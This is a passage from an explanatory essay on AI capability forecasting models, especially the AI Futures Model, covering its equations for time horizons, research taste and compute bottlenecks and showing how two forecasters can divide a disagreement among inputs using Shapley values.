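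GATE connects a forecast of AI capabilities to a model of the whole economy. Like Davidson's model, it has inputs for the compute that automation requires, but it also has economic inputs. Investment pays for computing power and research, which allow AI to do more of the economy's work, and the extra output can fund more investment. GATE therefore forecasts economic growth as well as automation. Neither Davidson nor GATE's developers claim that their models are particularly good at describing the period after AI takes over all AI research, so neither model is ideal for a dispute about how quickly superintelligence follows.

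### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model covers that period in more detail and begins with METR's time horizons. It estimates how effective compute has grown, plots the horizon against effective compute instead of the date, and extends the trend to find how much effective compute is needed to reach the horizon that the user thinks AC requires. If companies start adding computing power more slowly, they reach that amount later, but the amount doesn't change.

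The user also decides whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Suppose effective compute grows steadily and the next doubling takes 5 months. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months, at which point the horizon is infinite. Growth with shrinking doubling times is called *superexponential*. The developers prefer it because they expect AI to eventually outperform humans on tasks of any length, but a user can keep the doubling time constant or have it lengthen over time.

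Next, the model estimates how much coding gets done on the way to AC. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, which the developers fit to their estimate of today's coding uplift and to full automation at AC. The model adds human and AI labour on each task, then combines the tasks, assuming they are poor substitutes, so being very fast at most of them helps little if one is still slow. Extra coders working in parallel also bring diminishing returns, and by default four times as much coding labour has only twice the effect.

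Coders need computing power to run their experiments. The model combines the two into *experiment throughput*, roughly the amount of experimental work a company gets done:

experiment throughput = [α × computeᵖ + (1 − α) × labourᵖ]^(1/p)

Here α sets the relative importance of computing power, and p sets *substitutability*, how well one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The developers' median for p is −0.155. Because p is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as coding labour grows, and throughput approaches a ceiling that depends on computing power. The developers are very unsure how high this ceiling is, and their 90% range for the research speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 times to about 200 times. Computing power also has diminishing returns, so ten times as much counts as about 4.5 times as much in the equation.

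Research taste then multiplies throughput, because a company learns more from the same number of experiments if it chooses them well:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. AI taste improves with effective compute, and AIs replace the human researchers they surpass. The company's taste is the average taste of whoever remains, so it rises slowly while AIs are replacing only the weakest researchers and faster once everyone relies on the AIs' judgement.

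Research effort improves software efficiency, but ideas get harder to find:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

A higher β means that progress gets harder more quickly. If β is 1 and research effort doubles, software efficiency grows twice as fast at first. Once software efficiency has doubled, its growth rate returns to its original level, unless research effort has doubled again. Finally, higher software efficiency raises effective compute, which determines how much coding AI can do and how good its taste is, and the cycle repeats.

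The model outputs dates for AC, for an AI that matches the best human researcher's taste, and for TED-AI and superintelligence. The last two are less reliable because the developers convert skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly. The model has no separate input for training data. It also leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy, and Lifland thinks these effects could make takeoff faster.

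### Sliders and switches

The website puts five main sliders beneath its graphs, for the inputs that the AI Futures Project says influence the results most. The date of AC depends especially on the current doubling time, how much easier or harder each doubling gets, and the time horizon that AC requires. The time from AC to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI research taste improves. Other inputs can also lengthen takeoff, such as how much better the best human researchers are than the median, and how far an AI has to surpass the best researchers before it matches top experts in every field.

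An advanced section has many more parameters, as well as checkboxes that turn off whole features. Two people could use the checkboxes to locate a disagreement by turning off every feature that either of them doubts, checking that they get similar dates, and then turning the features back on one at a time until their dates diverge.

Users can easily misread what a slider does, however. One user made each horizon doubling no easier than the last, instead of 10% easier, and saw the time between AC and superintelligence grow from 2.7 years to more than 4. The user concluded that the horizon must affect takeoff directly, although the developers' description implied that it mattered only before AC. One of the developers suspected that takeoff was slower simply because it began later, when companies would be adding computing power more slowly. To check, the developer delayed AC in two ways. Making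 the doublings almost equally hard put AC in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months instead put them in December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff lasted equally long in both cases, as predicted by the developer, who added that a later AC also makes the S-shaped automation curve less steep. Two people comparing results could likewise think they disagree about takeoff when they only disagree about when it starts.

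### Entering a skeptic's view

A shared model is only useful if both sides can enter what they believe without choosing values they find absurd. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, a physicist objected to superexponential growth. He argued that an AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. A software engineer might spend a quarter of a 40-year career writing software, he reasoned, so no human could do a task longer than about ten years. He suspected that a horizon of one month at 80% reliability might be enough for a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo thought this view was reasonable and said the model could represent it with a constant doubling time and a lower horizon requirement for AC.

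The physicist would have to change both inputs, though. Lifland's horizon requirement is about 125 years, or 1,500 months. Reaching it from one month takes between ten and eleven doublings, which alone would take more than four years at 5 months per doubling. Another user made the doubling time constant, left the other settings alone and got AC in 2042, about a decade later than Lifland's median from the model. If the physicist had changed only the doubling time, he would have appeared to expect much slower progress than he did, because his objection was partly about what a time horizon means.

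Other objections are easier to enter into the model. A reader pointed out that METR mostly tests AIs equipped with basic software tools. With better tools, an AI might handle longer projects than its measured horizon suggests, so AC might not require such a long measured horizon. Lifland agreed that this could justify lowering the requirement somewhat, although METR has since tried other tools and he didn't think the effect was large enough to prioritise.

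Some people think recent progress has been unusually fast because companies have been expanding methods that will soon become too expensive. This view is harder to enter. Lifland allowed for it in December by choosing a current doubling time of 5.5 months, which was slower than the recent trend. But someone with this view thinks progress is fast now and will slow down later, so it would be more accurate to enter the fast rate and make each later doubling harder. The model allows this, but only with a gradual slowdown, so someone who expects an abrupt one would still have to approximate.

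The model also has to cover the stage that people disagree about. Sarma and colleagues describe economic skeptics who may expect AGI fairly soon but think that regulation, manufacturing and the slow reorganisation of companies will delay its effects. Such a person could accept every default in the AI Futures Model and still disagree with its developers about the economy in 2040, so GATE would suit that dispute better.

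None of the three models would help the two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration much with their dispute over when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The two sides could use the AI Futures Model to find out whether they also disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, but none of the three models calculates whether a superintelligence would take control or whether anyone would survive.

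### Complexity and default settings

Many people struggle to understand the AI Futures Model well enough to disagree with it precisely. One reader, who was collecting data on how time horizons relate to the speed of research, found the number of parameters overwhelming and felt forced to trust whoever had estimated them. The reader couldn't find all the equations in one place because many were hidden in drop-down menus on the website. The reader asked an AI system to compile them, but its summary left some terms undefined. A developer replied that a few parameters matter much more than the rest, pointed to the five main sliders and the checkboxes, and offered to make a table of every equation and symbol.

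The reader then visited the AI Futures Project's office, talked to Lifland and a colleague for about an hour, and left feeling they had a decent understanding. The reader's summary fits the whole chain of equations into a couple of pages and is in some respects easier to follow than the website. An hour can therefore be enough for somebody who already works in the field and can talk to the developers in person, but it probably isn't enough for a newcomer working alone. A venture investor wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that well-educated friends gave up immediately because of the acronyms and unfamiliar terms. Lifland answered that the project had aimed at a narrower audience than it had with *AI 2027*.

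Newcomers who disagree only about AC might do better with the three-input model of coding uplift. They can check its arithmetic by hand, which makes it harder for either person to blame the result on something hidden in the equations. But it can't help them with takeoff, and they may soon find its constant doubling time too simple.

Default settings can also make it hard to tell whether two forecasters agree. The AI Futures Model's website opens with Lifland's estimates, and anyone who leaves an input alone is using his value for it. If two skeptics each change three sliders and leave the rest alone, their dates might be close because they agree, or because they both accepted dozens of Lifland's numbers without having an opinion about them. The defaults could also influence the sliders they do change, if each skeptic starts at Lifland's value and stops adjusting when the result looks reasonable.

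The model influences even its developers' forecasts. Kokotajlo wrote in December that its results conflicted with his intuition about where things were heading, and that he had moved to later dates mostly because of the model. Having helped build it, he had more reason to trust it than a newcomer would, and a newcomer who defers to it is less likely to notice doing so.

The ranges of the sliders also matter. When the developer who was investigating takeoff tried to delay AC to 2040 using only the horizon requirement, the slider reached its maximum first. Even after making the doublings more nearly constant, the developer could delay AC only to July 2038. Someone who thinks AC requires an even longer horizon has to change a different input instead, which misrepresents their view. The equations also limit how quickly takeoff can accelerate, which could frustrate people who expect it to be extremely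 fast. Davidson's model has a different imbalance, because the reports on Epoch AI's website include a separate analysis with more aggressive assumptions about the compute that full automation requires, but no conservative counterpart. Another report does compare several scenarios.

People can guard against some of this by writing down their estimates, with ranges, before they see the defaults. If they have no opinion on an input, they should say so and not count the default as their own view. They can then run the model twice, once starting from each person's numbers, and see whether the same inputs account for the gap both times. They should also record which version they used, because the developers revise their estimates. Lifland's value for the current doubling time went from 5.5 months in December to 4.5 in April, so two people who copied his settings, one from December and one from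 April, would appear to disagree.

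## Dividing a timelines gap among its inputs

When two people enter their own numbers in the same model, they get two dates, and their inputs usually differ in several places. The most striking difference may explain little of the gap between the dates. To measure how much each difference contributes, they first agree on the milestone, the version of the model and the starting month, and each runs the model with their own numbers. Then they take one person's settings, replace a single value with the other person's, run the model again and note how far the date moved. They keep the new value and swap the next one, until the first person's settings match the second person's. The shifts in the date add up to the whole gap because the runs begin at one person's date and finish at the other's.

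### Sensitive inputs and cruxes

Modellers often rank their inputs by how much each one moves the result. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR varied one parameter at a time, drew the others at random from their ranges, and recorded the median year in which AI would do 99% of AI research and development. The two parameters that delayed that year most were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how slowly automation spreads as AI gets better. The other parameters had modest effects.

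A ranking like this tells a pair where to look first, but it doesn't tell them what they disagree about. A parameter to which both give the same value contributes nothing to their gap, however sensitive the model is to it. They might also differ tenfold over one of the parameters with modest effects, argue about it all afternoon and find that it was worth a few weeks. As a rough guide:

contribution to the gap ≈ sensitivity × difference between the two values

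This division is only approximate, because the forecast's sensitivity to an input can change between one person's value and the other's. It also depends on the model and the milestone. The time horizon that AC requires is one of the most influential inputs in the AI Futures Model, but METR's simple model works from how much AI speeds up research and has no slider for that time horizon. Within the AI Futures Model, a disagreement about how quickly AI's research taste improves may account for a large part of the gap between two people's superintelligence dates but only a small part of the gap between their AC dates.

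People can easily misjudge which input divides them. Someone might have later timelines because they expect slower progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, or because they think benchmarks are a weaker sign of progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that the first reason seems like common sense. Its survey partly supports this, since forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But Epoch AI describes the second reason as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. If Lifland and someone from Mechanize swapped doubling times, their dates might hardly change. Most of the gap would probably come from how long a time horizon they think AC requires.

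### A worked example

Suppose that Ana and Ben, who earlier disagreed about coding uplift, now use time horizons to forecast AC. They ignore everything in the AI Futures Model except the trend in the horizon, and they assume that each doubling takes as long as the last:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂ (horizon required ÷ horizon today)

Ana and Ben both accept a horizon of 16 hours today. Ana thinks AC requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, and that the horizon doubles every 4 months. Getting from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about 7 doublings, so she expects AC in about 28 months. Ben thinks AC requires a horizon of 20,000 hours and that the horizon doubles every 7 months. That takes about 10.3 doublings, so he expects AC in about 72 months.

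To divide the 44 months between them, they need two more runs, each combining one of Ana's values with one of Ben's:

| Horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 28 months (Ana) | 49 months |
| 20,000 hours | 41 months | 72 months (Ben) |

How much of the gap each input accounts for depends on which one Ana and Ben swap first. If they start from Ana's settings and swap the doubling time first, AC moves from 28 months to 49, and swapping the requirement then moves it to 72. The two shares are about equal, with 21 months from the doubling time and 23 from the requirement. If they swap the requirement first, AC moves from 28 months to 41, and swapping the doubling time then moves it to 72. The doubling time now accounts for 31 months and the requirement for only 13.

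Both orders are correct. Ben's requirement adds about 3.3 doublings, and his doubling time adds 3 months to every doubling. About 10 of the 44 months exist only because he holds both views, since each of his extra doublings also takes 3 months longer. All 10 are attributed to whichever input they swap second.

Restoring each value before swapping the next doesn't solve the problem. Starting from Ana's settings, the separate effects are 21 and 13 months, which leaves 10 months of the gap unexplained. Starting from Ben's, they are 31 and 23 months, which add up to 10 months more than the gap.

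The usual solution comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members when what each one adds depends on who has already joined. The *Shapley value* of a member is the average of what that member adds over every possible order of joining. Ana and Ben can treat their inputs as the members:

doubling time: (21 + 31) ÷ 2 = 26 months

requirement: (13 + 23) ÷ 2 = 18 months

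These shares add up to 44, and they are the same whether the pair starts from Ana's settings or Ben's. Today's horizon gets a share of zero because Ana and Ben agree about it, even though halving it to 8 hours would delay AC by 4 months for Ana and 7 for Ben.

As inputs are added, the number of runs needed grows more slowly than the number of orders. Two people who differ on all five of the AI Futures Model's main sliders have 120 orders to average over, but they need only 32 runs, one for each combination of their values. Each run takes about a second on the website, so they could do this by hand in an afternoon. With ten inputs they would need 1,024 runs and probably a script.

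The two orders also show how much of the gap would close if Ana and Ben learned the true doubling time. If it were 4 months, Ben would move to 41 months, 13 months from Ana, so 31 months of the gap would close. If it were 7 months, Ana would move to 49 months, 23 months from Ben, so 21 months would close. At 5.5 months, halfway between their estimates, 26 months would close, which is the Shapley value. They could report the range of 21 to 31 months along with the average, because the average alone doesn't show how much the result depends on who is right.

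The Shapley value is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't measure a fact about the world. If the model replaced the doubling time with two inputs, such as the growth of computing power and the progress that each increase produces, the requirement's share could change even though nobody had changed their mind. The method also relies on runs that combine Ana's beliefs with Ben's, and nobody could sensibly hold some of those combinations.

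### Exponential and superexponential growth

One of the most influential choices in the AI Futures Model is whether the time horizon grows exponentially or superexponentially. Kokotajlo reported the effect of changing this in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model. His own settings, with superexponential growth, put AC in 2029. Switching to exponential growth while keeping everything else fixed moved AC to 2034. When he then shortened the doubling time to about 4 months, the pace of recent progress, AC moved back to 2030.

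Someone who believed in exponential growth and a 4-month doubling time would therefore disagree with Kokotajlo about both inputs but have a date only a year from his, because in the order he tried them, one difference adds five years and the other removes four. Two people with similar dates can easily assume they agree and never look for cruxes, and they may be surprised when new data about one input makes their dates diverge.

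Kokotajlo's three runs aren't enough to calculate Shapley values, which would also require a run with both superexponential growth and a 4-month doubling time. The shorter doubling time would probably save less than four years in that run, because superexponential growth already shortens the later doublings.

The same choice has had very different effects in other runs:

| Model and settings | Superexponential | Exponential | Difference |
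|---|---|---|---|
| Model behind *AI 2027*, Lifland's settings | January 2027 | September 2028 | 20 months |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's settings | 2029 | 2034 | 5 years |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings | About 2031 | 2042 | About 11 years |

The comparison is rough, because the dates in the top row are for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than AC, and the 2042 in the bottom row comes from a user who changed the slider on the public website. But the differences are too large to come from these details. In the older model, AI sped up research so much before the milestone that the shape of the trend could add or remove less time. Lifland's settings in the newer model require a very long horizon, so there are many more doublings to shorten. Delays also lead to further delays, because the AI Futures Project expects computing power and research staff to grow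 more slowly in later years.

Simple arithmetic shows how strongly the shape of the trend interacts with the horizon required. This table starts from a horizon of one hour and a first doubling of 5.5 months, and ignores changes in the growth of computing power:

| Horizon required | Each doubling 10% quicker | Every doubling equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 30 months | 41 months |
| 10 working years | 43 months | 79 months |
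| 125 working years | 47 months | 99 months |

If every doubling takes the same time, raising the required horizon from 10 years to 125 adds 20 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it adds only 4 months, because the last few doublings take little more than a month each. The required horizon could therefore be a bigger crux between two people who expect exponential growth than between two who expect doublings to keep getting faster.

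The table also shows when swapping one value at a time gives a misleading answer. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that he should have kept his other settings fixed when he switched to exponential growth, because the switch changed how he interpreted a time horizon. He normally interprets it as the task length beyond which an employer would do better to hire a human. Under that interpretation, an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Somebody who expects both exponential growth and AI that overtakes humans needs a different interpretation, and probably a much lower requirement for AC.

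When somebody holds two views for the same reason, it makes more sense to swap them together and give them a single share of the gap. The physicist from the AI Futures Project's blog, for example, assumes a constant doubling time and a one-month requirement. Starting from the table's 47 months, swapping in only his constant doubling time delays AC by more than four years, to 99 months. Swapping in both assumptions brings it forward from 47 months to 41.

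The disagreement about growth itself is partly about logic and partly about data. Kokotajlo finds it implausible that an AI which reliably did ten-year projects would still need four more doublings, at the usual pace, before it could do 160-year projects. The physicist replied that any real system's horizon is finite, and compared time horizons to the ratings of chess programs, which have kept rising steadily for years after the programs overtook humans. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog brought up Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Better computers helped engineers design better chips, but growth didn't become superexponential. This is a good reason to doubt that a technology which speeds up its own development must grow superexponentially. It matters less for Kokotajlo's argument about long projects, which would apply even if AI didn't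 speed up research.

Recent data fits both settings. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, which could mean that growth is superexponential or that the doubling time has become shorter. Kokotajlo leaned against the superexponential reading for two reasons. Progress also sped up on other benchmarks, where nobody expects superexponential growth. Companies had also begun spending much more on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, and they couldn't keep increasing that spending at the same rate. He still thought it plausible, though not likely, that the speed-up was the start of a much steeper rise. Two forecasters could agree on this data but account for it with different sliders, and they would then get similar forecasts for next year and very different ones for 2032.

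### Lifland's and Kokotajlo's settings

Lifland and Kokotajlo both used the AI Futures Model in December 2025, with different settings:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the time horizon | Superexponential | Superexponential |
| Current doubling time | More than 4 months | 5.5 months |
| Horizon required for AC | Less than 125 years | 125 years |
| Model's median date for AC | 2029 | Late 2030 |
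| Final median date for AC | 2029 | Mid-2032 |

Their final medians were about two and a half years apart, but their settings can explain only a year or so of that. The rest came from Lifland, who moved his date back by about a year and a half after running the model, while Kokotajlo left his median where the model had put it. If the two had swapped every setting, more than half of the gap would have remained. (The AI Futures Project's April update gave Lifland's earlier median as early 2032, which would make the gap a few months smaller and the adjustment correspondingly shorter.)

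Superexponential growth contributes little to the remaining year if both men expect doublings to shorten at about the same rate. Their forecasts are very sensitive to this input, but it is not much of a crux between them, even though it is a large crux between either of them and the physicist. The rate would still need checking, because small differences matter. With a requirement of 125 years, the simple arithmetic above gives 47 months if each doubling is 10% quicker than the last and 53 months if each is 8% quicker. Those two percentage points change the forecast more than raising the requirement from 10 years to 125 does.

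The clearest difference is the horizon required for AC. Kokotajlo set his requirement lower because he thought AI would need far less than a 125-year horizon to automate enough coding for experiments and research taste to become the bottleneck. This makes his date earlier, but may not account for the whole one-year gap. In the simple arithmetic, cutting the requirement a hundredfold, from 125 years to 15 months, brings AC forward by only 8 months if each doubling is 10% quicker than the last. The effect may be larger in the full model, where computing power grows more slowly in later years, so other settings may matter less than this arithmetic suggests. The December post compares the two forecasters' results but doesn't include runs that mix their settings, which would be needed to tell how much of the gap each setting explains.

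The doubling time looks like a weaker candidate for explaining the gap. Lifland chose 5.5 months instead of the recent pace of 4 months, and Kokotajlo treated 4 months as a departure from his own setting. Both had a similar reason, that recent progress might be temporarily fast.

The website's default settings were originally Lifland's, and *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* lists four newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, that mistakenly presented the resulting date as Kokotajlo's view. The AI Futures Project then changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings. Two forecasters who say they started from "the defaults" should therefore check whose settings those were. For forecasts made since August 2026, they should also record how much weight each of them gave to the model's three ways of estimating what AC requires, which the *Q2.5 2026 timelines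 update* (2026) explains.

### The five years between two models

The same method can be used on one person's forecasts from two different models. With Lifland's median settings, the model behind *AI 2027* put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the AI Futures Model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the difference of about five years as follows:

| Change | Delay | What changed |
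|---|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly about how the time horizon grows | 1 year | Parameters |
| Less help from AI in research before the milestone | 2 years | Equations, and a bug |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year | Projected inputs |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 year | Equations |

When people say that a forecaster has updated, they usually mean changes like the new estimates. About 0.6 years of that delay came from new data, because horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted. The slower growth in computing power and staff is also a change in numbers that a user could in principle have entered in either model. The other three years came mostly from changes in how the model worked.

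One of those changes concerned what happens when AI speeds up research. In the older model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the doubling lasted. The developers hadn't realised the older model assumed this. The AI Futures Model uses diminishing returns instead.

The newer model also uses a different estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In the older model, an AI halfway to that milestone on a log scale of effective compute was also halfway there on a log scale of research speed. For example, if a superhuman coder made research 25 times as fast (an invented figure), an AI at the halfway point would make it 5 times as fast, since 5 × 5 = 25. The speedup before the milestone is much smaller in the newer model. About half of this change came from fixing a bug in the older calculation,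 and the other half from choosing a more cautious method.

Finally, in the older model, software progress depended only on labour, so a company with vastly more AI coders could make correspondingly faster progress even without enough computing power to test their ideas. In the newer model, a shortage of computing power limits progress.

These are structural changes because no values for the older model's inputs would have expressed them properly. A critic in April 2025 who thought a shortage of computing power would hold research back could enter that view only by distorting another input, such as the doubling time.

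The larger model makes some of these disagreements easier to divide, because its settings can reproduce parts of the older one. For example, setting β to zero removes the assumption that software improvements get harder to find, so two people can swap that assumption like any other value and calculate its share of the gap. The shares also depend on the order of the changes here. Slower growth in computing power probably causes more delay in a model where experiments need computing power than in one where they don't, so the one-year figures for those two changes might have been different if the developers had made them in the opposite order.

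Two people who both relied on the older model would not have discovered its problems by swapping inputs. The same mistakes would have affected both runs, so they could have divided the gap between their dates perfectly among the inputs while both dates were several years too early.

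## Dividing a disagreement about takeoff speed

The AI Futures Model gives a later and slower takeoff than the model behind *AI 2027*. As AI improves, it makes research 2 times faster, then 4 times, then 8 times. Much of the difference in speed between the models comes from how long each of these doublings takes compared with the one before. In the older model, this ratio was about 0.7, so each doubling took 30% less time than the last. In the newer model, with Lifland's median settings and better research taste as the only source of speed, it is about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer.

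Such differences build up quickly. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about 10 months at a ratio of 0.7 and six and a half years at 1.2. People who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff may disagree about whether the ratio is above or below 1 without having mentioned it.

### Research taste against harder ideas

In the AI Futures Model, research taste multiplied by experiment throughput gives research effort, which improves software. To find out whether taste could drive a takeoff alone, the developers suppose that AI has replaced every human AI researcher and that the company gets no more computing power or coding labour. Experiment throughput then stays constant, and effective compute grows only when software improves. The result depends on m, the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and on β, which sets how quickly new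 ideas get harder to find. With ∝ for "is proportional to":

taste ∝ (software efficiency)^m

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ taste ÷ (software efficiency)^β

Combining the two lines gives:

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ (software efficiency)^(m − β)

If m is larger than β, each software improvement makes the next one come sooner, even if nothing else changes. The developers call this a taste-only singularity. If m is smaller than β, progress continues but keeps slowing.

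The developers' median result uses an m of 0.248 and a β of 0.315. At these values, effective compute has to grow about 16-fold for taste to double. By then ideas are about 2.4 times harder to find but the company's taste has only doubled, so the next doubling takes 2.4 ÷ 2 = 1.2 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. If β stayed the same, taste would have to double with every ninefold increase in effective compute for progress to speed up.

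That isn't very far from the median, and Lifland's ranges for the inputs are wide. In 38% of his simulations m is larger than β, and in 17% the doublings shorten at least as sharply as they did in the *AI 2027* model. Two forecasters who share his medians could therefore give different probabilities of a runaway takeoff because one has narrower ranges.

The developers attribute most of the difference between the older and newer models to their estimate of how quickly taste improves. For the older model, they guessed how long human researchers would need, without AI's help, to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and worked backwards from that to the strength of diminishing returns. For the newer one, they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on various other measures.

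A disagreement about m can be split into two questions: how many standard deviations AI climbs above the median researcher for each doubling of effective compute, and how much each standard deviation improves taste. In the model, each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. Two people might agree that AI will soon match the best human researchers but disagree about how much more those researchers get out of an experiment than their colleagues do. A survey with 12 responses suggested that a constant multiplier is reasonable within the human range. If the same multiplier applied beyond that range, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median's taste. A reader who had studied the model closely had no idea whether this was right.

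Because the outcome depends on m relative to β, people can agree about takeoff while disagreeing about both m and β. Suppose Ana thinks m is 0.25 and β is 0.3, while Ben thinks m is 0.35 and β is 0.4. Both expect each doubling to take longer than the last, by about 15% for Ana and 10% for Ben. If they then learned that m was really 0.35, Ben's forecast would stay the same, but Ana would have to conclude that each doubling takes 9% less time than the last. They could find this disagreement before any new evidence arrived by swapping their values one at a time, as they would to explain a gap in timelines.

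A takeoff can also be fairly quick without meeting the condition, because companies will probably keep adding computing power and AI will keep getting better at coding. In a middling run of the full model, about five years pass between AC and superintelligence. So a disagreement about whether takeoff lasts three years or eight could be about the supply of chips, even if both people think m is smaller than β.

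Kokotajlo disagrees with how his own model relates takeoff speed to timelines. In the model, an early AC tends to come with a fast takeoff, partly because some of the same inputs speed up both. He suspects that a late AC could bring an extremely fast takeoff, since companies would have far more computing power by then. Two people who compare only their median dates for AC and superintelligence would miss a disagreement like this.

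### The ceiling on experiments

Takeoff also depends on how much faster research gets when coding labour is abundant but computing power isn't. The formula for experiment throughput gives the answer, with p (economists usually write ρ) for the substitutability of labour and compute:

throughput = [α × computeᵖ + (1 − α) × labourᵖ]^(1/p)

Counting today's compute and today's labour as 1 each makes today's throughput 1 as well. If labour grows without limit while compute stays at 1 and p is negative, only the compute term is left:

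ceiling on throughput = α^(1/p)

With equal weights, α is ½. At the developers' median p of −0.155, the ceiling is then 2 multiplied by itself about 6.45 times, or roughly 87 times today's throughput. This table gives throughput for that value and for two more pessimistic ones:

| p | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.155 | 2.9 | 13 | 87 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
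| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The rows differ by a factor of more than 40 on the right of the table but are close together on the left. A company with ten times as many researchers and the same compute would struggle to tell from its own experience which row described it. People who disagree about p can therefore agree about nearly everything that has happened so far.

They can also agree about p and disagree about the ceiling, because the ceiling also depends on α. If α is two thirds, the ceiling at p = −0.155 falls from 87 to about 14. Spending data could help estimate α. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows for a similar model that if a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the research budget equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. At today's levels, this percentage for compute is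 α. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. This suggests a lower ceiling, although it isn't quite the share used in the formula.

In the AI Futures Model, the ceiling limits the number of experiments but doesn't apply to taste. Taste is a separate multiplier on throughput, so an AI that picks better experiments keeps speeding up research long after extra coders have stopped helping.

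### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Tom Davidson has since worked on takeoff at Forethought, a research organisation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which he wrote with Thomas Houlden, simulates progress after AI has automated AI research. In the simulation, compute stays constant, including compute for experiments, while research labour grows in proportion to software quality. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to more compute and half to better software. Software would therefore have to improve twice as fast to maintain the recent pace of AI progress. Whether it could depends on how much extra labour achieves without extra compute.

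*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) summarises the arguments on each side. Those who expect an intelligence explosion think researchers can manage with fewer large experiments if they design and choose them more carefully and try ideas at a small scale first. Skeptics reply that researchers eventually have to test their ideas, which takes a lot of compute however good their thinking was.

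Whitfill and Wu turn this into a question about σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily compute and labour replace each other. It carries the same information as p, since σ = 1 ÷ (1 − p). Above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of compute indefinitely, and below 1 there is a ceiling. In their model, the speed at which software improves is proportional to:

(software quality)^φ × (research effort)^λ

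Here φ describes whether earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Once AI can do everything a researcher does, better software means more AI researchers. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to be above 1. If σ is below 1, it requires φ alone to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find the second requirement fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion with no help from AI.

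Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI examined the first requirement in 2024. According to Whitfill and Wu, they found it possible that φ + λ exceeds 1, though the evidence was imperfect and varied between fields. This finding can't settle the argument about bottlenecks, because the requirement applies only if labour can replace compute. A forecaster who thinks σ is below 1 could accept all their findings about returns to research and still expect no explosion.

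To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies shifted heavily from people to compute, the two are probably good substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1, from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. As AI models grow, a test at close to full size needs more compute, so the same number of chips can run fewer tests. With this measure, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because compute got cheaper relative to wages while a full-size experiment got more expensive, so the same shift in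 the companies' spending looks like substitution in the first calculation but not in the second.

The two estimates cover almost the whole dispute, from no ceiling to a ceiling at today's level, but neither is well supported. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, or nine times as much as the final training runs. The two sources may define research and training differently, and using the wrong ratio wouldn't distort the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant. If it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, especially the one based on experiments. Cunningham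 and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

The AI Futures Model shows why a value of σ from one model can't be used in another. Its median p corresponds to a σ of 0.87, and its β of 0.315 corresponds to a φ of about 0.69. Under Whitfill and Wu's conditions, those values rule out an explosion. Yet in 38% of Lifland's simulations, taste alone is enough to make progress run away. Whitfill and Wu count the careful choice of experiments as part of labour, so a shortage of compute limits how much it can help. The AI Futures Model treats it as taste, which has no such limit. Someone who believes that AI will be brilliant at choosing experiments should therefore raise σ in Whitfill and Wu's model but m in the AI Futures Model. The underlying disagreement is about how much anyone, however clever, can learn from a fixed number of experiments.

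### The strength of the loop today

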